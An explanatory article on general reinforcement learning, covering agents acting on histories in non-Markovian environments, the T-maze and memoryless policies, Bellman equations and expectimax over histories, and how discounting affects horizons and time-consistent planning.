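# General reinforcement learning: agents that act on histories in environments that need not be Markovian

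## What are the agent, the environment and the history?

General reinforcement learning is a branch of the theory of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error in environments of almost any kind. As in all reinforcement learning, the agent acts, observes what follows and receives a numerical reward, and it has to learn from these rewards how to get more of them. Standard theory makes the strong assumption that the current observation, usually called the *state*, contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. Such an environment is called a Markov decision process (MDP). General reinforcement learning drops this assumption, so what happens next may depend on anything the agent has done or observed since the beginning.

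Standard methods that rely on this assumption have worked well. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, counts among their successes a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself and an algorithm that reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 Atari video games. But he argues that a theory of human-level AI cannot rely on the assumption, because an agent in the real world observes only part of what matters and some of its mistakes are permanent. The alternative comes mainly from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, Leike's thesis supervisor, who from 2000 onwards built a theory of agents on a model with very few parts.

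### One cycle of the interaction

An agent and an environment take turns in a series of cycles. At the start of cycle t, the agent has a complete record of their interaction so far, called the history. The agent chooses an action, aₜ, and the environment returns a percept, eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The agent adds aₜ and eₜ to the history, and cycle t+1 begins. The history is empty before the first cycle, and after three cycles it is a₁e₁a₂e₂a₃e₃.

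Leike gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets it sends over a network, and its observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward may come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

Two functions fully describe the interaction between agent and environment. The agent's *policy*, π(a|h), gives the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. The environment, μ(e|ha), gives the probability of percept e after history h and action a. Either function may be deterministic, meaning that it assigns probability 1 to a single outcome. A percept can depend on current and past actions but not on future ones.

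Write hₖ for the history at the start of cycle k. The probability of a complete history of t cycles is then the product of what the two sides contribute in each cycle:

P(a₁e₁ … aₜeₜ) = π(a₁|h₁) · μ(e₁|h₁a₁) · … · π(aₜ|hₜ) · μ(eₜ|hₜaₜ)

The agent can influence this number only through the π factors. The environment determines the μ factors, which the agent does not know in most problems of interest.

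In a made-up and very simplified example, a thermostat sets a radiator to on or off once per cycle. The observation is the room temperature in whole degrees, and the reward is 1 if the reading is between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 otherwise. The radiator is slow, so a setting affects the room only one cycle later. With probability 0.9, the temperature moves one degree in the expected direction (up if the previous setting was on, down if it was off). Otherwise, it moves one degree the other way. The room starts at 19 degrees with the radiator cold. In the first cycle there is no reading yet, so the policy chooses on or off with equal probability. After that, it chooses on if the reading is below 19 degrees and off if it is 19 or above.

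| Cycle | History so far | Action (probability under π) | Reading and reward (probability under μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | on (0.5) | 18°, 0 (0.9) |
| 2 | on, 18°, 0 | on (1) | 19°, 1 (0.9) |
| 3 | on, 18°, 0, on, 19°, 1 | off (1) | 20°, 1 (0.9) |

The full history is on, (18, 0), on, (19, 1), off, (20, 1). Its probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9, or about 0.36. The room warms up in the third cycle, even though the thermostat has just chosen off, because the thermostat chose on in the second cycle.

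### From feedback to agents

The model originated in the study of feedback, which a thermostat uses. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, set out a common theory of control and communication for animals and machines, and formed the name "cybernetics" from the Greek word for steersman. In one of his examples, a person picks up a cigarette, and some measure of the remaining distance regulates the movement throughout. The simplest feedback machines measure their output and subtract the measurement from the input, so that the correction opposes any departure from the target. For example, a ship's automatic steering system turns the rudder according to the angle between the set course and the compass course, to reduce that angle.

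Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, came closer to the present model. He started from the Black Box problem in electrical engineering, in which an engineer has to deduce what is inside a sealed box by doing what he likes to its inputs and reading what he can from its outputs. Ashby treated the experimenter and the box as one system with feedback between them. The data were a long record of input and output states in order of time, which he called the protocol and which is called the history here. He concluded that all obtainable knowledge of the box comes from re-coding this record.

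Ashby also described how to look for order in such a record. The experimenter checks whether each combination of input and output always has the same successor. In Ashby's example, a protocol of seventeen steps with two possible inputs and four possible outputs, it always does, so the box behaves like a determinate machine. If the check fails, the experimenter can take more variables into account until it succeeds, as a chemist might start measuring chloride after finding that traces of it affect the result. Or he can look for statistical regularities instead of strict ones. Both remedies have close counterparts in reinforcement learning. The protocol lacks a goal, however. Ashby's experimenter wants only to know what the box does, and while he knows nothing about it, he may as well choose his inputs by throwing dice.

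Hutter first presented the model in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), under the heading "The cybernetic or agent model". The paper describes a cybernetic system as a control circuit with an input, an output and an internal state. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) explains that starting with this model avoids an argument about what intelligence means. The passages that introduce the model cite Russell and Norvig's AI textbook for the idea of an agent, and don't mention Wiener or Ashby. So Hutter seems to have taken the outline of the loop and some vocabulary from cybernetics by way of AI textbooks. He claimed no novelty for the mathematics at this stage, and called it the essence of sequential decision theory in a new form.

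Hutter's main addition to the loop was the reward. He draws the agent and the environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes). Each reads the tape that the other writes on, and each has a work tape that the other cannot read. Their roles would be symmetric except that the environment also scores the agent by sending it a reward. Hutter included the reward because he expected that humans would eventually be on the environment's side and would want to dictate what counts as good.

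Reward also carries less information than the feedback in Wiener's machines. The error in a ship's course has a direction and a size, which together determine the correction. A reward of 0 doesn't show whether the thermostat should have chosen the other setting, or in which cycle. But with reward, the designer no longer has to express the task as a quantity to hold steady, so the task can be winning a game of chess as well as maintaining a temperature.

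Hutter's definition also allows both the policy and the environment to depend on the entire exchange so far, with probabilities wherever the outcome is uncertain.

### States and the Markov property

Standard theory restricts this freedom on the environment's side. An environment has the *Markov property*, and so is an MDP, if the last observation and the current action settle the probabilities of the next percept:

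μ(eₜ|hₜaₜ) = μ(eₜ|oₜ₋₁aₜ) for every history hₜ

Everything in hₜ before the last observation then makes no difference, which is why observations in an MDP are called states.

The thermostat's readings do not have the Markov property. Suppose the reading is 19 and the thermostat chooses off. The next reading is 20 with probability 0.9 if the previous setting was on, but with probability 0.1 if it was off, so the current observation and action are not enough to determine the probabilities. The temperature of the room and the condition of the radiator together do have the Markov property, but the thermostat observes only the temperature. This makes the room a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is an MDP whose state is hidden and which the agent knows only through observations.

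Leike points out that learning agents are not Markov, because what they do depends on more than the last percept. An environment that contains a second learner is therefore usually not Markov either.

A simple way to restore the Markov property is to count the whole history as the state. The current state then contains the entire past, and the equation always holds. Hutter does this, so his model does not need to assume that the environment is Markovian, that the agent can observe everything relevant, or that the environment's behaviour stays the same over time. But a history only ever grows, so no state occurs twice in the agent's lifetime, and the agent cannot learn by returning to a state and comparing what happened there. Much of the theory of general reinforcement learning addresses this problem.

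### The aim, and what the agent believes

The agent aims to follow the policy that maximizes the expected sum of all future rewards, not just the next one. In Hutter's example, an agent plays a sequence of chess games, making one move per cycle and receiving a reward of 1 at the end of each game it wins. If it maximized only the next reward, it would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another and would play very badly. A sum over an endless future may be infinite, so Hutter (2007) gives the agent a finite lifetime, and Leike discounts rewards so that later ones count for less.

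If the agent knew μ, choosing the best policy would be a matter of calculation, though possibly an enormous one. In most cases it does not know μ. The usual answer, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits to the Bayesian tradition in statistics, is to replace the unknown environment by a weighted average of candidates. Let each candidate ν have a weight w(ν|h) that expresses how much the agent believes in it after history h, with all the weights adding up to 1. The mixture ξ predicts the next percept by averaging the candidates' predictions:

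ξ(e|ha) = the sum, over all candidates ν, of w(ν|h) · ν(e|ha)

When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule adjusts the weights:

w(ν|hae) = w(ν|h) · ν(e|ha) / ξ(e|ha)

A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the average, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. The policy does not appear in the rule because the agent's choice probabilities are the same whichever candidate is true, so they cancel.

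Suppose the thermostat considers two candidates and gives each a weight of 0.5. The first is the slow radiator. The second is a fast radiator, where each setting affects the room in the same cycle, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In cycle 1 the thermostat chose on and the reading fell from 19 to 18. The slow candidate gave this a probability of 0.9 and the fast one 0.1, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. In cycle 2 both candidates gave the rise to 19 a probability of 0.9, so the weights don't change. In cycle 3 the thermostat chose off and the reading rose again. The mixture had given this a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the weight of the slow radiator rises to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99. As cycle 2 shows, an agent learns about its environment only from actions whose results the candidates predict differently, and the action that earns the most reward may not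 be one of them.

When a candidate is deterministic, a single wrong prediction reduces its weight to zero, and the weight can never recover. The agent can therefore come to believe in the true environment only if that environment had positive weight from the start, and Leike assumes throughout that it did. This assumption is weak if the collection of candidates is large enough. The candidates of the agent AIXI, Hutter's best-known construction, include every environment that a program can simulate.

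### What the model assumes and what it drops

The model still assumes that time comes in discrete cycles and that the environment waits for the agent to act. Leike concedes that this looks unnatural for a robot in a continuous world, but argues that the robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies. The reward comes from outside the agent as a number in the percept, so the theory doesn't explain where the number comes from or whether it measures what the designers wanted. Both Hutter (2007) and Leike require the sets of possible actions and percepts to be finite and the rewards to be bounded, mainly so that a best policy exists.

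The most criticized assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and grants that it fits a program playing chess or Go much better than it fits a machine that is part of the world it acts on.

General reinforcement learning gives up other assumptions, and Leike lists four that are typical of the literature. Dropping the first two also drops the Markov property, which the list does not name. A POMDP with infinitely many states can represent any environment, since its hidden states can be the histories themselves. Leike keeps the assumption of computability for part of his work, arguing that quantum mechanics and general relativity, as physicists now formulate them, are both computable.

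| Assumption in standard theory | What it means | In general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Full observability | The agent needs no memory to act optimally | Dropped |
| Finite state | The environment has only finitely many states | Dropped |
| Ergodicity | The agent can recover from any mistake | Dropped |
| Computability | A computer could calculate the environment's behaviour | Not needed for the basic model; Leike keeps it for his results on what agents can compute and on several agents together |

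## Why is the current observation not enough to act well?

In an MDP, the best policy that uses only the current observation does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. Outside MDPs, a policy that uses the history can do much better, even in an environment as simple as a corridor with a single signal.

### The corridor

An agent enters a corridor and observes a signal, which is "left" or "right" with probability 1/2 each. It then passes through k sections that all look the same, where it can only walk forward. At the junction at the end, the agent turns left or right and receives a reward of 1 if the turn matches the signal and 0 otherwise.

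An agent that remembers the signal always earns 1. An agent that uses only its current observation sees the same junction after either signal, so it turns left with the same probability p in both cases. Its expected reward is

½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

for every p.

A short memory may not help either. When the agent reaches the junction, it has made k + 2 observations: the signal, the k sections and the junction itself. If its policy uses the last m observations, these include the signal only when m is at least k + 2. Otherwise the agent earns ½, as it would with no memory. For example, an agent that remembers four observations can use the signal in a corridor with two sections but not in one with three.

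The agent may have seen the signal long ago, but storing it takes very little memory. According to *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), an agent facing R possible signals has to carry log₂ R bits to the junction (one bit for left or right) and nothing afterwards. Most of the trained networks that solved the task carried exactly this amount, and several carried up to half a bit more.

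Researchers call the corridor the T-maze, which *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) traces to work by Bakker in 2001. In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give the same two values for their version, 1.0 for the best policy and 0.5 for the best policy without memory. They also use a variant in which the starting point shows a false signal and the true one is one step behind it, so the agent has to walk away from the junction to find out which way to turn. This detour is worthwhile only if the agent still remembers the signal when it reaches the junction.

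In the Endless T-Maze of *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent passes through a series of corridors, each beginning with a new signal that indicates the correct turn at its end. The reward is 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. If both signals are equally likely, an agent without memory averages 0 per junction, so it falls further behind an agent that turns correctly with every corridor. An agent with memory has to remember the newest signal and forget the previous one, which no longer applies.

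### How the Markov property fails

Hutter (2014) writes in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that most interesting real-world problems are neither finite-state, nor stationary, nor Markov. The current observation can leave out relevant information for several reasons, which call for different kinds of memory.

The corridor is a case of *hidden state*. The signal still determines which turn is rewarded, but the agent can no longer see it. Leike's example is a shopper who has to remember what to buy, because nobody in a supermarket can see what is missing at home. The experiments in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) use a grid of tiles in which the agent observes only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. All tiles away from the walls look identical, and those that sometimes give a large reward look like empty ones. The agent has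 to work out where it is from its earlier actions and observations.

A property of the whole environment can also be hidden from the agent. In one of Hwang and colleagues' tasks, a simulated two-legged robot observes the positions and velocities of its joints, but not the masses and friction coefficients, which differ between episodes. The same push from the same posture therefore has different results in different episodes. No single observation reveals the friction, so the robot has to infer it from the results of many earlier movements.

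Other environments depend only on the *last few observations*. One frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is, but it takes two to show which way it is moving. Leike reports that most Atari games are MDPs if an observation consists of the four most recent frames. Hutter counts classical physics as approximately second-order Markov, meaning that the last two observations are enough. Two successive positions of an object give its velocity, and where it goes next depends only on its position, its velocity and the forces on it.

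The rules may also *change over time*. Suppose a machine has two levers and a blank display. The left lever gives a reward of 1 in each of the first hundred cycles, and the right lever gives a reward of 1 in each of the next hundred. An agent that uses only the display gets an average total of 100 over the 200 cycles, whatever probability it assigns to each lever, while an agent that counts cycles can get 200. The agent needs to remember only how much time has passed, not any observation. A clock on the display would restore the Markov property, but the agent would see each reading only once.

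Finally, the environment may contain *another agent that learns*. Suppose the agent chooses heads or tails each round and receives a reward of 1 if an opponent guesses its choice wrong. The opponent guesses the side that the agent has played more often so far, or heads if the counts are equal. Whether heads wins in this round therefore depends on the agent's entire record of play. An agent that always plays heads never wins, one that flips a coin wins half the rounds on average, and one that starts with tails and then alternates wins every round.

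These failures do not always reduce the agent's reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on how far back an agent has to look. The limit is the larger of two numbers. The first is how many recent observations, with the actions between them, are needed to predict the expected reward as well as the whole history does. The second is how many are needed to predict the next observation as well as the whole history does. Some optimal policy needs no more memory than this limit. In the corridor the limit is k + 2, and the best policy needs all of it. (Ni and colleagues trained agents that kept the signal for 1,500 steps.) But the limit can be far too high. If a simulated robot receives its entire reward at the end of an episode, the reward depends on everything it did, yet the best policy may need only the current observation.

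### Acting without memory

In the guessing game, the coin flipper does better than an agent that always plays heads and, unlike the alternating player, needs no memory. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed including such random policies in the search when an agent cannot observe the state.

The main example has two states that look the same to the agent and two actions, A and B. In each state, one action is right and the other is wrong. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, where the other action is right. The wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent in the same state. We compare policies by the sum of their rewards, with each reward that arrives n cycles from now multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is a number below 1.

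| Policy | Rewards | Discounted sum | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe the state and choose the right action | R in every cycle | R/(1−γ) | 10 |
| Alternate A and B, starting with the wrong one | −R, then R for ever | −R + γR/(1−γ) | 8 |
| Flip a coin in every cycle | 0 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the same action, starting with the right one | R, then −R for ever | R − γR/(1−γ) | −8 |

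A deterministic memoryless policy must always choose the same action, because the observation never changes. Even with a lucky start, it falls short of the optimum by 2γR/(1−γ), or 18 in the last column, and the shortfall grows without limit as R grows. Singh and colleagues use this to argue that methods designed for MDPs can perform much worse even when an environment is only slightly non-Markovian, since confusing two states is enough to cause an arbitrarily large loss.

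The coin flip helps because an agent that always chooses A soon reaches the state where A is wrong and stays there. An agent that flips a coin leaves that state after two cycles on average. In the corridor, randomising is useless because the agent turns only once. Singh and colleagues relate their result to game theory, where the best strategy in a zero-sum game can be random because the opponent's move is likewise a hidden state.

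Randomising recovers only part of the loss. The coin-flip policy still falls R/(1−γ) short of the optimum, and this gap can also be arbitrarily large. Alternating does much better, but the agent must remember whether the current cycle is odd or even. Singh and colleagues set this option aside because they were looking for policies without memory.

An agent without memory may have no policy that is best in every state. In an MDP, a single policy achieves the highest possible value in every state. Singh and colleagues give a counterexample for hidden states, in which two places look the same but action A gives a reward of 100 in one and −100 in the other, and action B does the reverse. Making A more likely raises the value of one place and lowers the value of the other. They therefore recommend judging such policies by their average reward per cycle, though they admit that their definition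 of the best policy is somewhat arbitrary. They write that the only reason to leave out policies with memory is to save computation.

Later work narrows down where randomness is needed. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that an agent never has to randomise after an observation that only one state can produce. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that every POMDP has a best memoryless policy with limited randomness. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) questions whether random policies generally beat deterministic ones in practice, partly because of experiments by Cohen and Parmentier.

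These losses are all worst cases, and memoryless policies often do much better. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) states that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory, but in its experiments the gap was no more than 20% on 60% of the problems. Popular benchmarks may also make memory look less important than it is. Ni and colleagues point out that many of them, including Atari games and simulated robots, closely resemble MDPs and need very little memory.

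Giving up memory does not make the problem easy either. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that Littman proved finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm finds it efficiently in every case. The agent may therefore need a great deal of computation to find a policy that still misses most of the available reward.

### From MDPs to general environments

The classes of environment form a sequence in which each contains the one before.

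| Class | What the next percept depends on, besides the current action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | The last observation | Chess against an opponent whose strategy never changes |
| m-th-order Markov | The last m observations and the actions between them | An Atari game seen one frame at a time |
| Finite POMDP | A hidden state, one of finitely many | A corridor of random length with no upper limit |
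| General | The whole history | The opponent who guesses the more frequent side |

An MDP is the case m = 1. Every m-th-order environment is also a finite POMDP, because its hidden state can be the last m observations and actions, which have only finitely many combinations.

The corridor of random length shows why a finite POMDP need not be m-th-order Markov for any m. Suppose each section is followed by another with probability 0.9 and otherwise by the junction. The hidden state consists only of the signal and whether the agent is in the corridor or at the junction. Yet for every m, some corridors are long enough that the last m observations don't include the signal. Such corridors become rare as m grows. An agent that uses the last 50 observations loses the signal in fewer than 1 in 100 corridors. This fits a result by Yu and Bertsekas, cited in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic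 POMDPs*, that deterministic policies with a finite memory of the past can get arbitrarily close to the best policy for a POMDP. However, no single memory length works for all POMDPs.

The guessing opponent is not a finite POMDP, because it must track how far heads is ahead of tails, and this lead can be any whole number. If heads is ahead by 100, the opponent keeps guessing heads through the next 100 tails, and if heads is ahead by 101, through the next 101. With finitely many hidden states, the opponent would have to use the same state for two different leads, and it would eventually make the wrong guess.

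A POMDP with infinitely many states, though, can represent any environment, including the guessing opponent, because its hidden states can be the histories. When the agent takes action a in state h, the state changes to hae with probability μ(e|ha), and the agent receives e, the last percept in the new state. Each percept therefore has the same probability as under μ. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, as the Markov property requires.

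Aslanides and colleagues start from a hidden Markov state in this way and say that this loses no generality. The construction works for any environment μ because it assumes nothing about μ, but for the same reason it gives the agent no information about μ. Methods for POMDPs usually assume finitely many states, while this construction has infinitely many.

### Treating the whole history as the state

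The construction also suggests an objection to general reinforcement learning. The agent can see its own history, so the "hidden" state is visible to it, every environment is an MDP, and a theory of non-Markovian environments seems unnecessary.

The objection is formally correct, but it doesn't help an agent that has to learn. Leike notes that algorithms for MDPs, and their guarantees, typically depend on visiting every state many times, or even infinitely often. But no history ever repeats, so the agent sees the result of only one action for each history it reaches. Because histories don't repeat, Hutter rules out any learning algorithm based on how often the agent has visited each state.

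The number of possible histories also grows quickly. With 2 actions and 10 possible percepts, each cycle multiplies it by 20. There are 8,000 histories of three cycles, about 10¹³ of ten cycles, and about 10²⁶ of twenty cycles. Going through all the histories of twenty cycles at a billion per second would take more than three billion years.

Restarting the task helps only if the number of histories is small. Suppose the agent can walk the original corridor many times, starting a new history each time. Only two histories lead to the junction, one for each signal, so the agent can easily learn which turn is rewarded after each signal. Now suppose that each section of the corridor also shows one of ten wall patterns, chosen at random and irrelevant to the reward. In a corridor with 20 sections, 2 × 10²⁰ histories lead to the junction, and the agent will almost certainly never see the same one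 twice. It still needs only one bit from the past, the signal, but if the whole history is the state, any difference in the patterns makes a different state.

An agent can learn from histories only if what it finds out after one history also applies to others. A Bayesian mixture makes this possible because each candidate environment assigns probabilities to percepts even after histories that have never occurred. The agent can also group many histories into one state, which in the corridor would mean ignoring the wallpaper and keeping the signal. An agent that already knows μ doesn't need to estimate probabilities from counts, so it can treat the history as the state and calculate which action is best.

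## How are value and the best action defined when no history repeats?

An agent that knows its environment can work out the best action if it can put a number on how good each history is. This number is the history's *value*, the expected sum of future rewards if the agent follows a given policy π from then on. For now, a reward n cycles ahead again has weight γⁿ, with γ below 1. For a history h at the start of cycle t, the value is

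V(h) = the expected value of rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Q(h,a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. V*(h) and Q*(h,a) are the highest values that any policy achieves.

Everything after the first reward in this sum has a common factor γ. What remains inside the bracket, rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + …, is the same kind of sum one cycle later, and its expected value is V(hae). Averaging over the percepts, and then over the agent's own choices, gives

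Q(h,a) = the sum, over all percepts e, of μ(e|ha) · [r + γV(hae)]

V(h) = the sum, over all actions a, of π(a|h) · Q(h,a)

where r is the reward in e. For the best values, a maximum replaces the average over actions:

Q*(h,a) = the sum, over all percepts e, of μ(e|ha) · [r + γV*(hae)]

V*(h) = the largest Q*(h,a) over all actions a

These are the *Bellman equations* for histories. The agent can maximize separately after each history because its choice after one history does not restrict its choice after any other. So a single policy achieves V* after every history, which a policy without memory cannot always do.

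### Equations that never close

In an MDP, the Bellman equations relate each state's value to the values of the states that can follow it. Suppose there is one state, and every cycle gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the state's value v satisfies v = 1 + 0.9v, so v = 10. An MDP with fifty states gives fifty equations in fifty unknowns.

Hutter points out that the equations for histories are not self-consistency equations of this kind. The history on the right is always longer than the one on the left. Adding an equation for the longer history introduces even longer histories, so there are always more unknowns than equations.

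If the histories in the one-state example count as states, the equations are V(h₁) = 1 + 0.9V(h₂), V(h₂) = 1 + 0.9V(h₃) and so on. Setting every value to 10 solves them, but so does setting V(hₜ) to 10 + (1/0.9)ᵗ, because the excess over 10 grows just fast enough to cancel the discount. The equations alone don't rule out this second solution. We also need the fact that discounted rewards of at most 1 can't add up to more than 10. Hutter still uses the equations, but for proofs.

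### Planning by expectimax

A planner can end the chain of equations by ignoring all rewards after the next m cycles. The longest histories then have value 0, and the planner works backwards from them. It averages over percepts with the probabilities from μ, takes the maximum over actions, and repeats both steps until it reaches the present. This procedure is called *expectimax*.

Take the thermostat with the slow radiator, where each setting affects the room one cycle later and a reading from 19 to 21 degrees earns 1. The room is at 20 degrees and the last setting was off. The next reading will be 19 with probability 0.9 and 21 with probability 0.1, and both earn 1. A planner that looks one cycle ahead therefore finds no difference between on and off. Looking two cycles ahead, it finds one:

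| Setting now | Chance of a second reward if the next reading is 19 | Chance if it is 21 | Expected sum of both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.82 |
| Off | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.18 |

(The sums leave out discounting.) The best action is on, although a simple thermostat that switches off at 19 degrees or above would be off.

Expectimax defines the best action in a general environment, but it is hardly ever a practical way to find it, because the number of histories multiplies with every cycle. Planning m cycles ahead takes on the order of (|A||E|)ᵐ steps, where |A| and |E| are the numbers of actions and percepts. With 2 actions and 10 percepts, planning 459 cycles ahead involves 20⁴⁵⁹ histories, or about 10⁵⁹⁷. In an MDP with 2 actions and 10 states, the best value depends only on the state and the number of cycles left, so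 the planner can calculate it once for each state and cycle and reuse it. This takes 200 multiplications per cycle, or 91,800 for all 459 cycles.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

The number 459 comes from the discount. Leike allows any discount that gives each cycle t a weight dₜ of at least 0, as long as the weights have a finite sum. Write Γₜ for the total weight of cycle t and all later cycles. Leike divides the value by Γₜ, so that it lies between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards do. The *effective horizon* for a small fraction ε is the smallest number k for which

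Γₜ₊ₖ / Γₜ ≤ ε

The next k cycles carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight. Leike shows that ignoring later rewards changes the value of any policy by at most ε.

In *geometric* discounting, the weights are γᵗ and the ratio is γᵏ. For γ = 0.99, the ratio is 0.01002 at k = 458 and 0.00992 at k = 459, so it takes 459 cycles to cover 99% of the weight. It takes 44 cycles for γ = 0.9 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999.

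The geometric horizon is the same at any age, but other discounts have horizons that grow or shrink:

| Discount | Weight of cycle t | Cycles with 99% of the weight, seen from cycle 100 | Seen from cycle 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99ᵗ | 459 | 459 |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | about 113 | about 942 |
| Power | 1/t² | about 9,900 | about 990,000 |
| Fixed lifetime of 10,000 cycles | equal up to cycle 10,000, then 0 | 9,802 | 1 |

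The subgeometric horizon grows roughly with the square root of the agent's age. (The formula used here is −2√t·ln ε + (ln ε)². Leike's table omits the factor 2, which seems to be a slip, since his approximation of Γₜ gives the formula with the 2.) The power horizon grows in proportion to age, so an agent twice as old looks twice as far ahead.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares the reasons for choosing different discounts. Geometric discounting fits an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ in each cycle and doesn't care what happens afterwards. It is easy to analyse, but it makes the agent almost indifferent to the distant future. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per cycle that begins in 1,000 cycles and never ends is worth less than a reward of 0.0001 per cycle that begins now. A discount whose horizon grows as the agent ages avoids this fixed limit on how far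 ahead the agent looks, and Lattimore and Hutter note that people, too, become less short-sighted as they get older. A fixed lifetime gives all its cycles equal weight, but the designer has to know the lifetime in advance.

### Why a best policy exists

Without discounting, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the agent is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it does so in cycle t. Waiting one more cycle always increases the reward slightly, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

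Lattimore and Hutter prove that this cannot happen if the discount weights have a finite sum, the sets of actions and observations are finite, and the rewards are bounded. The proof uses the fact that two policies that agree for the first k cycles can differ in value only through later rewards, which have little total weight when k is large.

Some sequence of deterministic policies has values that approach the supremum. There are finitely many first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share the same one. Among these, infinitely many also agree on every history of one cycle, because there are finitely many ways to assign actions to those histories. Repeating this selection for longer histories fixes an action for every history, which defines a policy. For any k, this policy agrees for k cycles with policies from the sequence whose values are arbitrarily close to the supremum, so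 its own value must equal the supremum.

### Plans that stay best as time passes

A policy that looks best to an agent now may not look best later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. The hyperbolic discount, which gives a reward n days ahead the weight 1/(1 + n), produces this reversal. At first, the later payment is worth 110/32 = 3.44 and the earlier one 100/31 = 3.23. Thirty days later, the later payment is worth 110/2 = 55 and the earlier one 100.

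To find out which discounts avoid such reversals, Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use different weights at different ages. Let d(k,t) be the weight that an agent in cycle k gives to a reward in cycle t. Its plans stay best in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k,t) = αₖ · d(1,t) for all t ≥ k

The agent may multiply all its weights by the same positive factor without changing which policy has the highest value. But it must keep the ratio between any two weights fixed. If the ratio for two cycles changed, one could choose a reward for each cycle so that the agent's preference between the two rewards switches.

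Many discounts depend only on the delay, so the agent gives a reward ten cycles ahead the same weight at every age. Of these, only geometric discounting meets the condition, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 for a related model. The power discount in the table also meets it, because it assigns weights to fixed cycles rather than to delays. If the agent restarted the power curve in every cycle, it would keep changing its plans.

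An agent that always looks a fixed number of cycles ahead can do as badly as possible. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1/2 in the first cycle, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third and so on. An agent that counts only the current and next cycles waits in the first cycle because 2/3 is more than 1/2. It waits again in the second because 3/4 is more than 2/3, and it continues this way without ever collecting anything. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 in the third cycle, as it planned from the start. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) avoids the problem by fixing the end of the agent's life in advance.

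This matters for expectimax because a planner that looks m cycles ahead and replans every cycle has such a moving horizon. Programs for chess and similar games search to a fixed depth in this way. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely does serious harm in such games, presumably because few of them reward endless delay. They also prove that small changes in the weights from one cycle to the next cause only a small loss. Rounding a geometric discount or cutting it off far enough ahead therefore does little harm.

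An agent that knows its preferences will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Suppose that in cycle 1 it weights the first three rewards by 2, 1 and 2, but that in cycle 2 it will weight the second and third by 3 and 1. It can take a reward of 4 now and nothing later, which is worth 8 by its cycle 1 weights. Or it can take 1 now and choose in cycle 2 between a reward of 3 at once and a reward of 1 followed by 3. By the same weights, taking 1 now is worth 9 in total if the agent later waits for the 3, and 5 if it doesn't. But in cycle 2 it will prefer the immediate 3, by 9 to 6, so it should take the 4 now. Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always a policy from which no single self wants to deviate. There may be several such policies with different values, which they take as another reason to use consistent discounts.

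### Goals that depend on the past

So far, the goal has been to maximize a sum of rewards. Many researchers accept Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximizing the expected sum of a received reward. Whether this is true depends on what the reward can be a function of.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies a designer who wants to use rewards to get an agent to do a task in an MDP. The reward may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one form of the problem, the designer has a set of acceptable policies, and the reward has to make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.

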